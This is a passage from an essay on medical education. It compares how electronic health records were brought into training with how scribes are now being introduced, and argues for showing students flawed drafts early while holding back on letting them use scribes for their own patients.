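Raka and colleagues see the same delay that occurred when hospitals adopted EHRs. Medical schools largely restricted students' access to the new records and didn't provide formal training, partly because of concerns about billing, note quality and patient safety. The AMA eventually called for structured training after observing that poor preparation was affecting first-year residents. In their 2014 paper on intensive care charts, Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of nine basic EHR tasks in which interns needed help 7% to 37% of the time, depending on the task. Simulation has remained rare in EHR training.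 *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a review of EHR teaching in residency, found only four studies that used it.

Raka and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because EHRs replaced an older system of documentation while scribes add to an existing one. The effect on writing practice is a more important difference for learning. A student without access to the EHR could still write practice notes on paper, so she mainly missed the chance to learn the software. A student without a scribe gets more practice in writing, whereas one who receives a scribe too early may get less. The experience with EHRs is therefore a good reason to show students flawed drafts early in their training, but a much weaker reason to let them use scribes for their own patients.
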